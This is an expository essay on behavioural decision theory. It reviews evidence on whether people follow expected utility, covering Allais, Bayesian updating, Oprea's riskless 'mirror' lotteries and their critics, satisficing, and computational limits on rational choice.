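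Prospect theory had four adjustable numbers and expected utility had one, so Fudenberg and colleagues couldn't tell whether prospect theory did so well because it was right or because it was flexible. One remedy is to measure how restrictive a theory is as well. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that this means testing how well the theory can fit artificial data, because if it can fit almost anything, its fit to real choices is only weak evidence for it. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes scoring a theory on all the predictions it allows, instead of only the best-fitting ones, so that a theory scores lower if many of its possible settings predict badly.

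The gap between the theories almost disappears in the Californian students' data. Dembo and colleagues report that when the economists Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay fitted the theories to each student separately, expected utility was 85.1% complete on average and its rivals 85.2%. Two differences from the Zurich study probably explain most of this. Ellis and colleagues allowed each student her own attitude to risk. Their students also faced three equally likely states, so a theory that distorts probabilities had little chance to fit better, whereas in Zurich the probabilities varied from lottery to lottery.

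*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict how often people would choose each gamble in 60 new pairs. The paper expresses accuracy as a number of people, so a model that scores 10 predicts the next person's choices about as well as the average choice of ten people who have already faced the same pair.

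The winning entry combined machine learning with psychological theory and scored 23.7. The only entry that used no theory of behaviour came sixteenth out of twenty, with 15.2. Plonsky and colleagues gave no score for expected utility, but they tested some alternatives to it on problems with known probabilities and no feedback. On these problems, the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2 and a model called BEAST scored 15.2.

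BEAST simulates thousands of people. Each takes the difference between the two gambles' average winnings, adds the difference between a few outcomes they imagine for each gamble, and adds random noise. According to *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), the imagined outcomes represent four tendencies: avoiding immediate regret, protecting oneself against the worst outcome, trying to come out ahead rather than behind, and treating all outcomes as equally likely. The model therefore starts with an expected-utility maximiser who cares only about average winnings, and adds several systematic departures.

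*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) summarises a larger study by Peterson and colleagues (2021), in which people chose between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. The researchers used neural networks to fit a utility function of any shape to these choices, while allowing for random errors. They did the same for prospect theory. A network that didn't have to follow any theory still predicted the choices better than all the existing theories.

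Peterson and colleagues could match that network by mixing the classic theories. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the mixture changes with features of the gambles, such as their best and worst outcomes and how widely the outcomes vary. If this is right, people value money and probabilities somewhat differently from one gamble to the next, and no single utility function can capture that.

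However, these predictions are for groups, and a single utility function can fail to fit a group's choices even if every member maximises expected utility. Suppose half the group cares only about average winnings and the other half is very cautious. A utility function between the two would describe neither half and might predict the group's choices badly.

Allais's choices don't have this problem, because no maximiser would switch between them, however much the members of the group differed from each other.

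### Do people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule?

In most of these studies, the experimenters told people the probabilities. A Bayesian expected-utility maximiser must also revise probabilities correctly when new evidence arrives. Since the 1960s, psychologists have used bags of coloured chips to test whether people do this.

In a well-known experiment by Ward Edwards, one bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people say there is a 70% to 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag, but the correct answer is 97%.

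The calculation is easier with odds. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The odds start at 1 to 1, so four more reds than blues raise them to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which would be about right for only one more red than blue.

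To separate the possible errors, researchers usually fit people's answers to the equation

log(new odds) = *c* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(old odds).

A Bayesian has *c* = 1 and *d* = 1. If *c* is less than 1, people give too little weight to the evidence (under-inference). If *d* is less than 1, they give too little weight to what they knew beforehand (base-rate neglect). The economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed these experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2019) and found that people typically make both errors.

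Kahneman and Tversky's taxi problem is the standard example of base-rate neglect. In a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Before the testimony, the odds on blue are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "blue" if the taxi was blue than if it was green, so the odds become 60 to 85, or a 41% chance. The most common answer is 80%, which is what people would say if they ignored the proportion of taxis of each colour.

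The two errors can partly cancel out when the evidence contradicts the base rate, but they compound when the two agree. In the taxi problem, where the witness contradicts the base rate, a person whose *c* and *d* are both 0.5 would answer 46%, which is close to the correct 41%. If the witness had said the taxi was green, agreeing with the base rate, the same person would answer 83%, when the correct answer is 96%.

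*c* also varies with the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in sports betting and financial markets. They suggest that people know which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat all evidence as closer to moderate than it is. An experimenter who uses only strong evidence will therefore conclude that people are too slow to change their minds, and one who uses only weak evidence will conclude the opposite.

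### Ellsberg's choices

Some choices suggest that people have no single set of probabilities to update. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When every bet has the same prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow wins in both bets of the second pair. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, but they fit the maxmin rule of assuming the worst about unknown probabilities. Red has a known chance of one third, and "black or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds. The chance of black could be as low as zero, and the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as one third.

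### Who comes closest?

In all three of Echenique and colleagues' panels, average *e\** was lower among people aged 16 to 34 than among people over 65, and lower among people with jobs than among those without. People also came closer to expected utility if they did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, or if they responded faster when counting digits while ignoring their value. Education made a clear difference only in the Dutch panel. In one American panel, men came closer than women, and households with incomes above $100,000 came closer than those with less than $20,000.

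Echenique and colleagues compared these groups one characteristic at a time, so the effects of different characteristics may overlap. For example, people over 65 are less likely to have jobs, so part of the apparent effect of work may be an effect of age.

Dohmen and Gerasimou similarly found that participants with higher cognitive ability, measured by a 16-question reasoning test, made more consistent choices. Among participants who were inconsistent in the first round, those who had become consistent by the last round had higher scores than those who hadn't.

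University laboratories mostly recruit young people who are good at tests, so their results probably overstate how closely the public follows expected utility. The survey panels cover a much wider range of ages and incomes, but only in two rich countries and only among people willing to answer long questionnaires online. Both kinds of study use unfamiliar tasks and mostly small prizes, so they don't measure how the same people choose when they know a subject well, have a lot at stake and can take advice.

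## Are the departures mistakes or genuine preferences?

The evidence is divided. People often correct violations of transitivity once they see them, but experiments haven't shown that violations of independence are mostly mistakes.

Two women might both give the usual answers to Allais's two choices, then hear a friend explain why those answers conflict with expected utility. The first says she made a mistake and changes an answer. The second understands the explanation, keeps both answers, and gives them again a year later. Expected utility describes what the first woman wants, and her payoff loss measures how far she fell short of it. No utility function for money describes what the second woman wants, and her answers may get her exactly what she wants. An economist who treated her as a maximiser who makes mistakes would mispredict her choices and give her bad advice.

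Steadiness alone doesn't show that a departure is a preference, since people can make the same mistake for years.

### The case for preferences

People depart from expected utility in similar ways across many studies. They tend to value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average of $22.50. With losses, the pattern reverses, and people pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss and gamble to escape a likely one. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern, and prospect theory explains it by supposing that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Random mistakes seem unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

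Caution over small sums is another regular departure. Many people would refuse a coin toss that could lose them $10 or win them $11. The usual explanation for caution in expected-utility theory is that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that this explanation has absurd consequences. It implies that anyone who would refuse the toss however rich or poor they were would also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum at all.

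To see why, count the utility of the last $10 she owns as one unit.

- Because she refuses the toss, her next $11 are worth at most one unit. No dollar is worth more than the one before it, so the last $10 of that $11 are worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
- If she already had that $11, she would refuse the toss again. The following $11 are therefore worth at most 10/11 of a unit, the $11 after that at most (10/11)², and so on. This series adds up to 11 units, so no prize can be worth more than that to her.
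- Each $10 she loses costs at least as much as the $10 before. The first two cost at least one unit each, the third at least 1.1 units and the tenth more than 2. Losing $100 therefore costs at least 14 units.

The result holds even if she refuses the toss only below a certain level of wealth. Rabin considered someone who has $290,000 and refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 whenever she has less than $300,000. She would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $718,190.

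Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a person who regularly refuses the small toss probably isn't maximising the expected utility of her wealth. She may be making a mistake, or she may dislike losses as such. An economist could keep the theory by assigning utilities to gains and losses instead of total wealth, but then the utility of the same final sum would depend on where she started.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that departing from expected utility can be fully rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she says that a person must judge how much she wants each outcome and how likely it is, but also how far a chance of doing well makes up for a risk of doing badly. Expected-utility theory settles this last question for everyone, and Buchak would let each person settle it for herself. Her formula for a gamble with two outcomes is

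value = utility of the worse outcome + *r(p)* × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse).

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *r* is the person's own function for weighting that probability. If *r(p)* = *p*, the formula gives expected utility.

Suppose a woman's utility rises in proportion to money, and her *r(p)* is the average of *p* and *p*². She counts an 80% chance as 72%, so she values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,880 and takes the certain 3,000 instead. In Allais's second choice, she counts a 20% chance as 12% and a 25% chance as 15.6%. She therefore values the 20% chance of 4,000 at 480 and the 25% chance of 3,000 at 469, and takes the 20% chance of 4,000. She gives the usual answers to both choices without making a mistake by her own standard. She also refuses Rabin's small toss, which is worth about −$2 to her, but accepts an even chance of losing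 $100 or winning $1,000, which is worth about $312.

Critics object that such a person has trouble with sequences of choices. Suppose she has a one-in-four chance of being offered Allais's first choice. Beforehand, she values a plan to gamble on the 4,000 at 480 and a plan to take the certain 3,000 at 469, so she plans to gamble. If the offer arrives, she will want the certain 3,000 instead. She would therefore pay up to 11 in advance for someone to hold her to her plan. Weighting risk in this way may also lead her to turn down free information. Buchak accepts that consequence but denies that it is irrational.

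Her theory doesn't justify every departure that prospect theory describes. For example, it doesn't justify changing a choice because a new description makes the same final sum look like a loss.

### Could noise produce Allais's pattern?

A group can give the usual answers to Allais's choices even if every member maximises expected utility with occasional mistakes (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*). The chances of winning in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so the gap in expected utility between the options is also a quarter as large. If people misjudge that gap by similar amounts both times, they will pick the wrong option more often in the second choice.

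For example, suppose four-fifths of a group slightly prefer the safer option and one-fifth prefer the riskier one ten times as strongly. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation 1.25 times the strength of the slight preference, 63% will take the safer option in the first choice but only 47% in the second, even though nobody's preference has changed.

Errors of this kind can at most halve the safer option's share, because people who prefer it will still choose it at least half the time. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, the share fell from 80% to 35%. This drop is slightly more than half, but with only 95 participants the excess could be due to chance.

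McGranaghan and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for valuations. Participants state what certain sum they value as much as an 80% chance of the larger prize, and what sum, with a 25% chance of winning it, they value as much as a 20% chance of the larger prize. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions, and errors should push the two answers up or down equally. In an online experiment with 900 people, the researchers found no systematic preference of Allais's kind, although noise still produced the usual reversal when the same people made choices.

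However, according to Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, the same researchers later concluded that such preferences do sometimes exist, and speculated that some people have "a preference for upside potential".

### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people judge their own violations of rules for choosing between lotteries. They showed the rules to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, using coloured circles to stand for the lotteries. Participants could let a rule make a choice for them or choose for themselves, and their pay could depend on the result. About 85% accepted each of six standard axioms, including transitivity, dominance and independence.

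The researchers also offered participants the opposite of each axiom, to catch people who would agree to anything. One such rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Only about 10% of participants accepted these rules.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who had accepted an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had rejected it. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants each conflict between the axioms they had accepted and their choices. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

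Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, checking whether people changed their choices to fit an axiom more readily than to fit its opposite. People did so for transitivity and for the rule that removing a rejected option shouldn't change their choice, but not clearly for independence. In a separate online study of independence by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people changed 31% of their conflicting choices to fit the axiom and 31% to fit its opposite. Some of them may have changed their choices because an experimenter had pointed out a conflict.

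These results don't show that violations of independence are preferences. Bayle and colleagues found no clear difference for dominance either, yet hardly anyone wants a lottery that gives them a worse chance of every prize. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, the method misses some mistakes.

Explaining the independence axiom to people doesn't reliably stop them from violating it. Bayle and colleagues cite an experiment by Humphrey and Kruse (2024) in which people kept violating the axiom after hearing Savage's arguments for it. Practice also had only a weak effect on such violations in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both ways of confronting people with their violations involve some "education" or "preaching". The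 results therefore depend partly on how well the experimenter teaches.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

If prospect theory's patterns come from attitudes to risk, they should disappear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by showing people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, participants would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the other version, which he calls a mirror, they would receive the total divided by 100, or $22.50 for certain. Participants compared each set with a list of rising sums of money, and the sum at which they switched from choosing the boxes to choosing the money showed how much they valued the set.

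No attitude to risk could justify valuing this mirror at anything but $22.50. Yet in the main experiment of 184 people, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, was about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors in valuing mirrors also showed stronger patterns in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that the patterns come largely from shortcuts people use when an option is hard to value.

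Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) reply that the experiment confused people, an argument Simonsohn summarises on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Most of the remaining quarter valued mirrors at exactly their payout and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount. In earlier studies the figure was about 3%.

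Careless answers can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. The average value of a 10% chance of $25 is near the bottom of the list of sums, so someone who picks a row at random will usually overvalue it. The same person will usually undervalue a 90% chance. Carelessness affects both mirrors and lotteries, so it could also explain why the two sets of errors are correlated.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that his critics' result depends on using medians. Even among people who made no errors on the questions, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct amounts in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained about as strong.

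He adds that the questions were meant to train people. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half as they went through the questions. Only 46% of the wrong answers about mirrors matched what a person would answer if they had mistaken the mirror for a lottery. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea argues that careless answering is the sort of behaviour he designed mirrors to detect.

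The averages and the medians are compatible. Most people who made no errors on the questions priced mirrors correctly, so trouble with the arithmetic probably doesn't explain how they valued lotteries. A minority mispriced mirrors, mostly in one direction, which shifted the average. The group may have included some people with unusual attitudes to risk and others who took shortcuts.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show these patterns without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the patterns as rational, and wrote that they must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They based the theory partly on general facts about perception, such as how people judge temperature relative to what they are used to. On that view, similar errors should appear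 in choices without risk.

Part of the dispute is over what "preference" means. Oprea uses the word for a ranking that reflects what is good for the person, while economists usually mean whatever ranking the person's choices reveal. In his shorter reply, Oprea says his paper supports one of two long-standing interpretations of prospect theory, a view closer to Wakker's than his title suggests.

If Wakker is right, the departures are both stable and irrational. People would be like an archer who aims at the target but whose arrows always land to the left of it. She would gladly adjust her sights, but until she does, the average of her shots will stay off-centre.

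### Three ways of looking for mistakes

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods of detecting mistakes to the same kinds of choice. A choice counts as improvable there if the person would choose differently with the same information and goals but a perfect ability to calculate.

In their main experiment, 999 Americans chose between a certain sum and a chance of winning $30. The certain sum was always $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average winnings, so a person who cared only about averages would take it half the time. In other choices, the researchers cut both options' chances of winning to a fifth of their original size, as in Allais's second choice. The "drop" in the table is how much less often people took the safer option after this cut.

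| Method | Choices | Took the certain sum | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check understanding | Person described the options correctly | 75% | 15 points |
| | Person described them incorrectly | 67% | 8 points |
| Ask about confidence | Confidence of at least 50 out of 100 | 78% | 19 points |
| | Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Remove the risk | Lotteries | 76% | 17 points |
| | Riskless versions | 64% | 14 points |

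Different methods of identifying mistakes give different answers. People who understood the options were more cautious and showed Allais's pattern more strongly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain either tendency. If low confidence is a sign of a mistake, then failing to be cautious and failing to show Allais's pattern are the mistakes. But if errors in riskless tasks are evidence of errors in risky ones, both caution and Allais's pattern look like mistakes.

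Bernheim and colleagues then found faults in all three methods. Checking people's understanding missed about a quarter of the objectively wrong choices in riskless tasks. Low confidence often had little to do with feeling that one had chosen badly, since someone can be sure a gamble was worth taking without being sure of winning. In a follow-up experiment, people explained why they weren't fully confident, and for half of the risky choices the main reason was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay.

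The riskless tasks were a problem because participants sometimes mistook them for lotteries. When participants had to describe the options before choosing, their descriptions implied some risk in 12% of the riskless tasks. In those tasks, they chose the certain-looking option 71% of the time and showed a drop of 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points in the other riskless tasks.

The researchers also ran a version closer to Oprea's, with a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. People took the certain-looking option in 53% of those tasks, with a drop of 2 points, but were as cautious as before about real lotteries. They still got 27% of the riskless choices wrong, but their errors were no longer much biased in either direction.

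These experiments weaken Oprea's argument, but they don't prove that people choose well under risk. They also suggest that his training questions may not have removed all the confusion. In the main experiment, people who made errors on practice questions were more likely to misread later tasks, even after being corrected.

Pure noise doesn't explain the risky choices either. Sometimes the same person saw both versions of a choice, with the certain sum $1 above the gamble's average and $1 below it. They rejected the larger certain sum but accepted the smaller one in only 6% of these cases, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen by coin toss.

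Enke and Graeber dispute the paper's interpretation of confidence. They repeated the survey of reasons with 206 people, and again "can't know for sure what you'll get" was the main reason given for about half of the uncertain choices. When asked what they meant by it, people said in 74% of those cases that not knowing the payoff made them unsure which lottery they preferred. The original survey hadn't offered difficulty in working out one's preference as a reason.

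They also deny that researchers have proposed low confidence as a general test for mistakes, though they admit that some of their earlier work was imprecise about this. They suggest that the departures may reflect imperfect information about one's own preferences. Suppose a man doesn't know exactly how risk-averse he is, and makes the best choice he can given that uncertainty. An adviser with no better information about him couldn't choose better for him. His choices might look inconsistent to an economist who assumed he knew his preferences, but he would be maximising expected utility as well as his self-knowledge allowed.

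### What would settle the question?

A genuine preference should survive a clear explanation of what it implies. To test this, experimenters could check that people can recognise a violation of independence, then show them their own violations with the best arguments for and against the axiom. They would also need to argue equally well for a bad rule, to see how many people revise their choices just to please the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules partly serve this purpose.

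A genuine preference should also stay the same when the experimenter asks about it differently. Oprea had people value lotteries both by choosing from a list and by naming a price. Switching between these methods changed the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. This is strong evidence against inferring a settled attitude to risk directly from such valuations, however one interprets the mirror results.

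Another test would keep the risk but make the lotteries easier to understand. If people became less cautious as the lotteries became simpler, their caution would look like a response to difficulty. Oprea thinks convincing evidence of this kind would complement his own, but warns that it is hard to tell whether a lottery has become easy to value. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiment, people who described the options correctly were slightly more cautious than the others, which favours preference over misunderstanding as the explanation.

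Experimenters could also offer people an adviser that estimates their utilities from very simple choices and then maximises expected utility for them. Before accepting or refusing, people would see where the adviser's choices differed from their own, and why. Those whose departures were mistakes should accept, at least if the help were free, while those who weight risk as Buchak describes should refuse. The same person might well accept the adviser's corrections to her cyclic preferences but reject its answers to Allais's choices.

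## How much of the gap do limited time and computation explain?

Limited time and computation explain why people take shortcuts, and a good shortcut can lead to choices almost as good as those of an expected-utility maximiser. They don't explain the whole gap, because people often choose no better when they have more to gain from choosing well.

In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people can rarely compare all their options, so they consider them one by one until they find one that is good enough. He soon named this satisficing. A woman looking for a flat, for example, sets a standard and takes the first flat that meets it. If she finds nothing for weeks, she lowers her standard.

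When searching takes time and effort, satisficing can be the best policy. Suppose someone looking for a flat scores each one from 0 to 100, every score is equally common, and the time and effort of a viewing are worth 2 points to her. If she can already take a flat that scores 80, the next one has a 20% chance of beating it, by 10 points on average. The expected gain is 2 points, which only makes up for the time and effort of the viewing. So she should take the first flat that scores 80 or more.

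This policy takes five viewings on average and gets her a flat that scores about 90, or 80 after deducting two points per viewing. If she viewed fifty flats and picked the best, she could expect a score of 98, but the deduction would be 100. Her standard doesn't have to be exactly right, since a standard of 60 or 90 would still leave her with 75 on average.

Satisficing can obey the axioms of expected-utility theory, as Camara points out in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021). For example, someone who is equally happy with any flat above her standard has a utility of 1 for all those flats and 0 for the rest.

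### The best use of limits, or just a rule that works?

In a 2020 review, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths described resource-rational analysis, which assumes that people maximise expected utility once we account for the time and effort thinking takes and the limits of memory and attention. On this view, the flat-hunter's standard should be roughly right, and should fall from 80 to 60 if each viewing comes to subtract 8 points. Ho and Griffiths hope that this approach can explain people's biases while keeping the main strength of expected-utility theory, its ability to make predictions about new situations. A list of biases is less useful for such predictions, because it's hard to know which bias will dominate.

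The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks people use a collection of fast rules, each suited to certain environments. He doesn't think they are maximising anything, even within limits on time and computation. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it works well where people use it. To catch a high ball, for example, a fielder watches it and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. This takes him to the right place without any calculation of where the ball will land.

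Gigerenzer also argues that ignoring information can improve decisions even when thinking takes no time or effort. The flat-hunter's standard of 80 was right only because she knew how common each score was. If she had to estimate this from the four flats she had seen, an elaborate calculation might give too much weight to chance features of those four, and a cruder rule might work better. A Bayesian could reply that a calculation that allowed for her uncertainty would avoid this mistake. But if Gigerenzer is right about the calculations people could do in practice, extra computing power wouldn't always bring them closer to the best choice.

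### Deciding from a few imagined cases

In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) work out how well people would choose if they imagined only a few possible outcomes. Suppose a woman predicts the winners of football matches that can't end in a draw. She earns £1 for each correct prediction and loses nothing for a wrong one. For one match, what she knows about the teams justifies 70% confidence that team A will win. She can't recall this number directly, but she can imagine how the match might go, and each time she does, there is a 70% chance that she imagines team A winning.

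If she imagines one match and names its winner, she picks team A 70% of the time. Her chance of being right, by picking A when A wins or B when B wins, is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If she imagines three matches and names the team that wins most of them, she picks A 78.4% of the time, and her chance of being right is 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 61%. An ideal Bayesian would always pick A and be right 70% of the time.

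Imagining matches also takes time, which she could spend on more predictions. The table assumes that each imagined match takes one second, and that reading and answering a question takes either 10 or 50 seconds.

| Matches imagined | Picks team A | Right answers | Right answers per hour (10 seconds to answer) | Right answers per hour (50 seconds to answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 180 | 36.0 |
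| 1 | 70% | 58% | 190 | 40.9 |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 170 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 152 | 41.5 |

With 10-second questions, she earns most by imagining a single match, even though she then picks the weaker team 30% of the time. With 50-second questions, she earns most by imagining three. If the questions took six seconds, she would earn most by guessing.

An ideal agent who knew at once which team was better would earn £252 an hour on the 10-second questions. The woman earns 25% less, but nobody who had to imagine one match at a time, and chose in advance how many to imagine, could earn more than she does. Her payoff loss is therefore 25% compared with the ideal agent, and zero compared with the best anyone could do under those constraints.

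Vul and colleagues also averaged over every level of confidence a person might have. They found that if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. They guess that acting takes about ten times as long as sampling in most laboratory tasks. More flexible policies need about as many samples. For example, if the woman stopped as soon as one team was two imagined wins ahead, she would be right 64% of the time and imagine about 3.4 matches on average.

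These results assume that each imagined case reflects everything the person knows, and Vul and colleagues accept that producing even one may take a lot of thought. Relying on a few samples is also dangerous when an unlikely outcome would be a disaster. In Russian roulette, one of a revolver's six chambers is loaded. Someone who imagines a single spin will overlook the bullet five times in six, and someone who imagines five spins will still overlook it about 40% of the time.

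Vul and colleagues suggest that people might avoid this by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they occur. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* uses a similar idea to explain why a car crash influences people more than a routine drive home. Giving extreme events extra weight may be a good use of limited time, though psychologists usually call it an irrational bias.

### Responding too weakly

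The flat-hunter should lower her standard when viewings become more expensive. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, gave people a similar problem. Participants set a minimum reward, and a computer drew rewards at random, charging for each draw, until one met the minimum. When draws became more expensive, people lowered their minimum by less than they should have.

Enke and colleagues ran 31 online experiments with about 8,200 people in total. In eight of them, the researchers knew the right answers, and in all eight, people responded too weakly to the quantity that mattered, a pattern the researchers call behavioural attenuation. One of the eight resembled the ticket-buying tasks that economists use to test for consistency. Participants received a utility function for two goods and earned a bonus if they spent a budget in nearly the best way. They responded too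 weakly to prices, and their own tastes can't explain this, because the experimenters had supplied the goal.

After each decision, participants said how sure they were that it was their best one. In 28 of the 30 main experiments, people responded more weakly when they were less sure. On average, responses were a third weaker when people thought there was a 50% chance they had chosen wrongly than when they had no doubts. Their doubts were partly justified, because in the tasks with right answers, people who were less sure tended to make larger errors, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

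Enke and colleagues explain this with a model in which people can work out the best decision only roughly, so they stay close to some default:

average decision = *λ* × best decision + (1 − *λ*) × default.

The weight *λ* is between 0 and 1, and it falls as the calculation becomes less reliable. In one of the tasks, participants divided training time between two horses. Suppose a coach should spend 80 of her 100 hours on the first horse, but her default is an even split and her *λ* is two-thirds. She will spend 70 hours on it on average. If the best number were 20, she would spend an average of 30. Her average therefore changes by only 40 hours when the best number changes by 60.

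Leaning towards the default of an even split can be sensible if it is a good first guess and a person's calculations are unreliable, because combining the two reduces her average error. Caution alone would push all her decisions in the same direction. But in 26 of the 30 tasks, unsure people's decisions were higher than those of surer people where they should have been low, and lower where they should have been high.

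People were usually most sure, and responded most strongly, near points where the answer was obvious, such as a wage of zero or a guaranteed prize. This may account for some of the behaviour that prospect theory explains by distorted probabilities. Enke and colleagues point out that the distortion reverses when researchers ask the question the other way round.

For example, suppose a man cares only about average winnings but responds too weakly, so his answers drift towards the middle of the range. A 10% chance of $20 is worth $2 to him, but when asked to value it he says $4, as if 10% counted as 20%. When asked what chance of $20 is as good as a certain $2, he says 20% instead of 10%, as if 20% counted as 10%. No consistent way of weighting probabilities gives both answers, because the smaller chance would have to count for more than the larger one.

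In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that two options are easier to compare if they are similar, or if one is better in nearly every respect. Difficulty comparing options can make people look as if they distort probabilities. Their theory would also help explain why Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants so rarely chose a lottery that was plainly worse than the alternative.

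Weak responses can't account for every departure from expected utility. People sometimes react strongly to things that should make no difference, such as whether the same result is described as a gain or a loss. Enke and colleagues also mostly varied one quantity at a time in their tasks, and they don't claim that all unusual preferences are really errors. Someone can care about fairness, for example, and still be unsure how much money to share.

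### Obeying the axioms can be costly

Camara's theorems show that an agent with limited computation may have to choose between obeying the axioms and doing well by its own goal. They concern people who make many decisions at once, such as investors choosing shares. Someone with 50 decisions and two options for each has more than a quadrillion possible combinations, and each further decision doubles the number.

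Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. This definition is generous, since many methods that meet it would still be far too slow for people, but checking every combination does not meet it.

Suppose the results of the decisions are interchangeable, as pounds from different investments are. Camara then proves that anyone whose choices are tractable and obey the axioms must be maximising a utility function of the form

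*u(x₁)* + *u(x₂)* + … + *u(xₙ)*,

where *xᵢ* is the result of decision *i*. A person with this utility function can make each decision as if the others didn't exist, which economists call narrow bracketing. The proof relies on the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check.

This rules out some ordinary goals. An investor who cares about her total income can have a utility function of this form only if each extra pound is always worth the same to her. When results aren't interchangeable, Camara's theorems allow a few links between decisions. For example, a woman can first work out which coat and sunscreen she would buy in each city, then decide where to live.

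A construction from one of Camara's proofs shows how much expected utility a person can lose by bracketing narrowly. An urn holds 100 balls, numbered 1 to 100, and someone will draw one. A man has 98 free bets on the draw, each paying £1 if it wins. He can put the first bet on ball 1 or on the pair 99 and 100, the second on ball 2 or on the same pair, and so on up to ball 98. His utility is the square root of his total winnings.

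If he considers each bet separately, the pair always looks better, because it has a 2% chance of winning instead of 1%. He therefore bets on the pair 98 times, which gives him a 2% chance of £98 and an expected utility of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. If he bet on the pair once and then on balls 2 to 98, he would have a 99% chance of £1 and an expected utility of 0.99. Bracketing therefore gets him about a fifth of the expected utility he could have had. With 10,000 balls and 9,998 bets, it would get him about a fiftieth.

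He would do much better with what computer scientists call a greedy rule. At each bet, he chooses whatever adds most to his expected utility, given the bets he has already made and ignoring those still to come. His first bet is on the pair. A second bet on the pair would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while a bet on ball 2 adds 0.01. So he bets on ball 2, then ball 3, and gets the best possible result.

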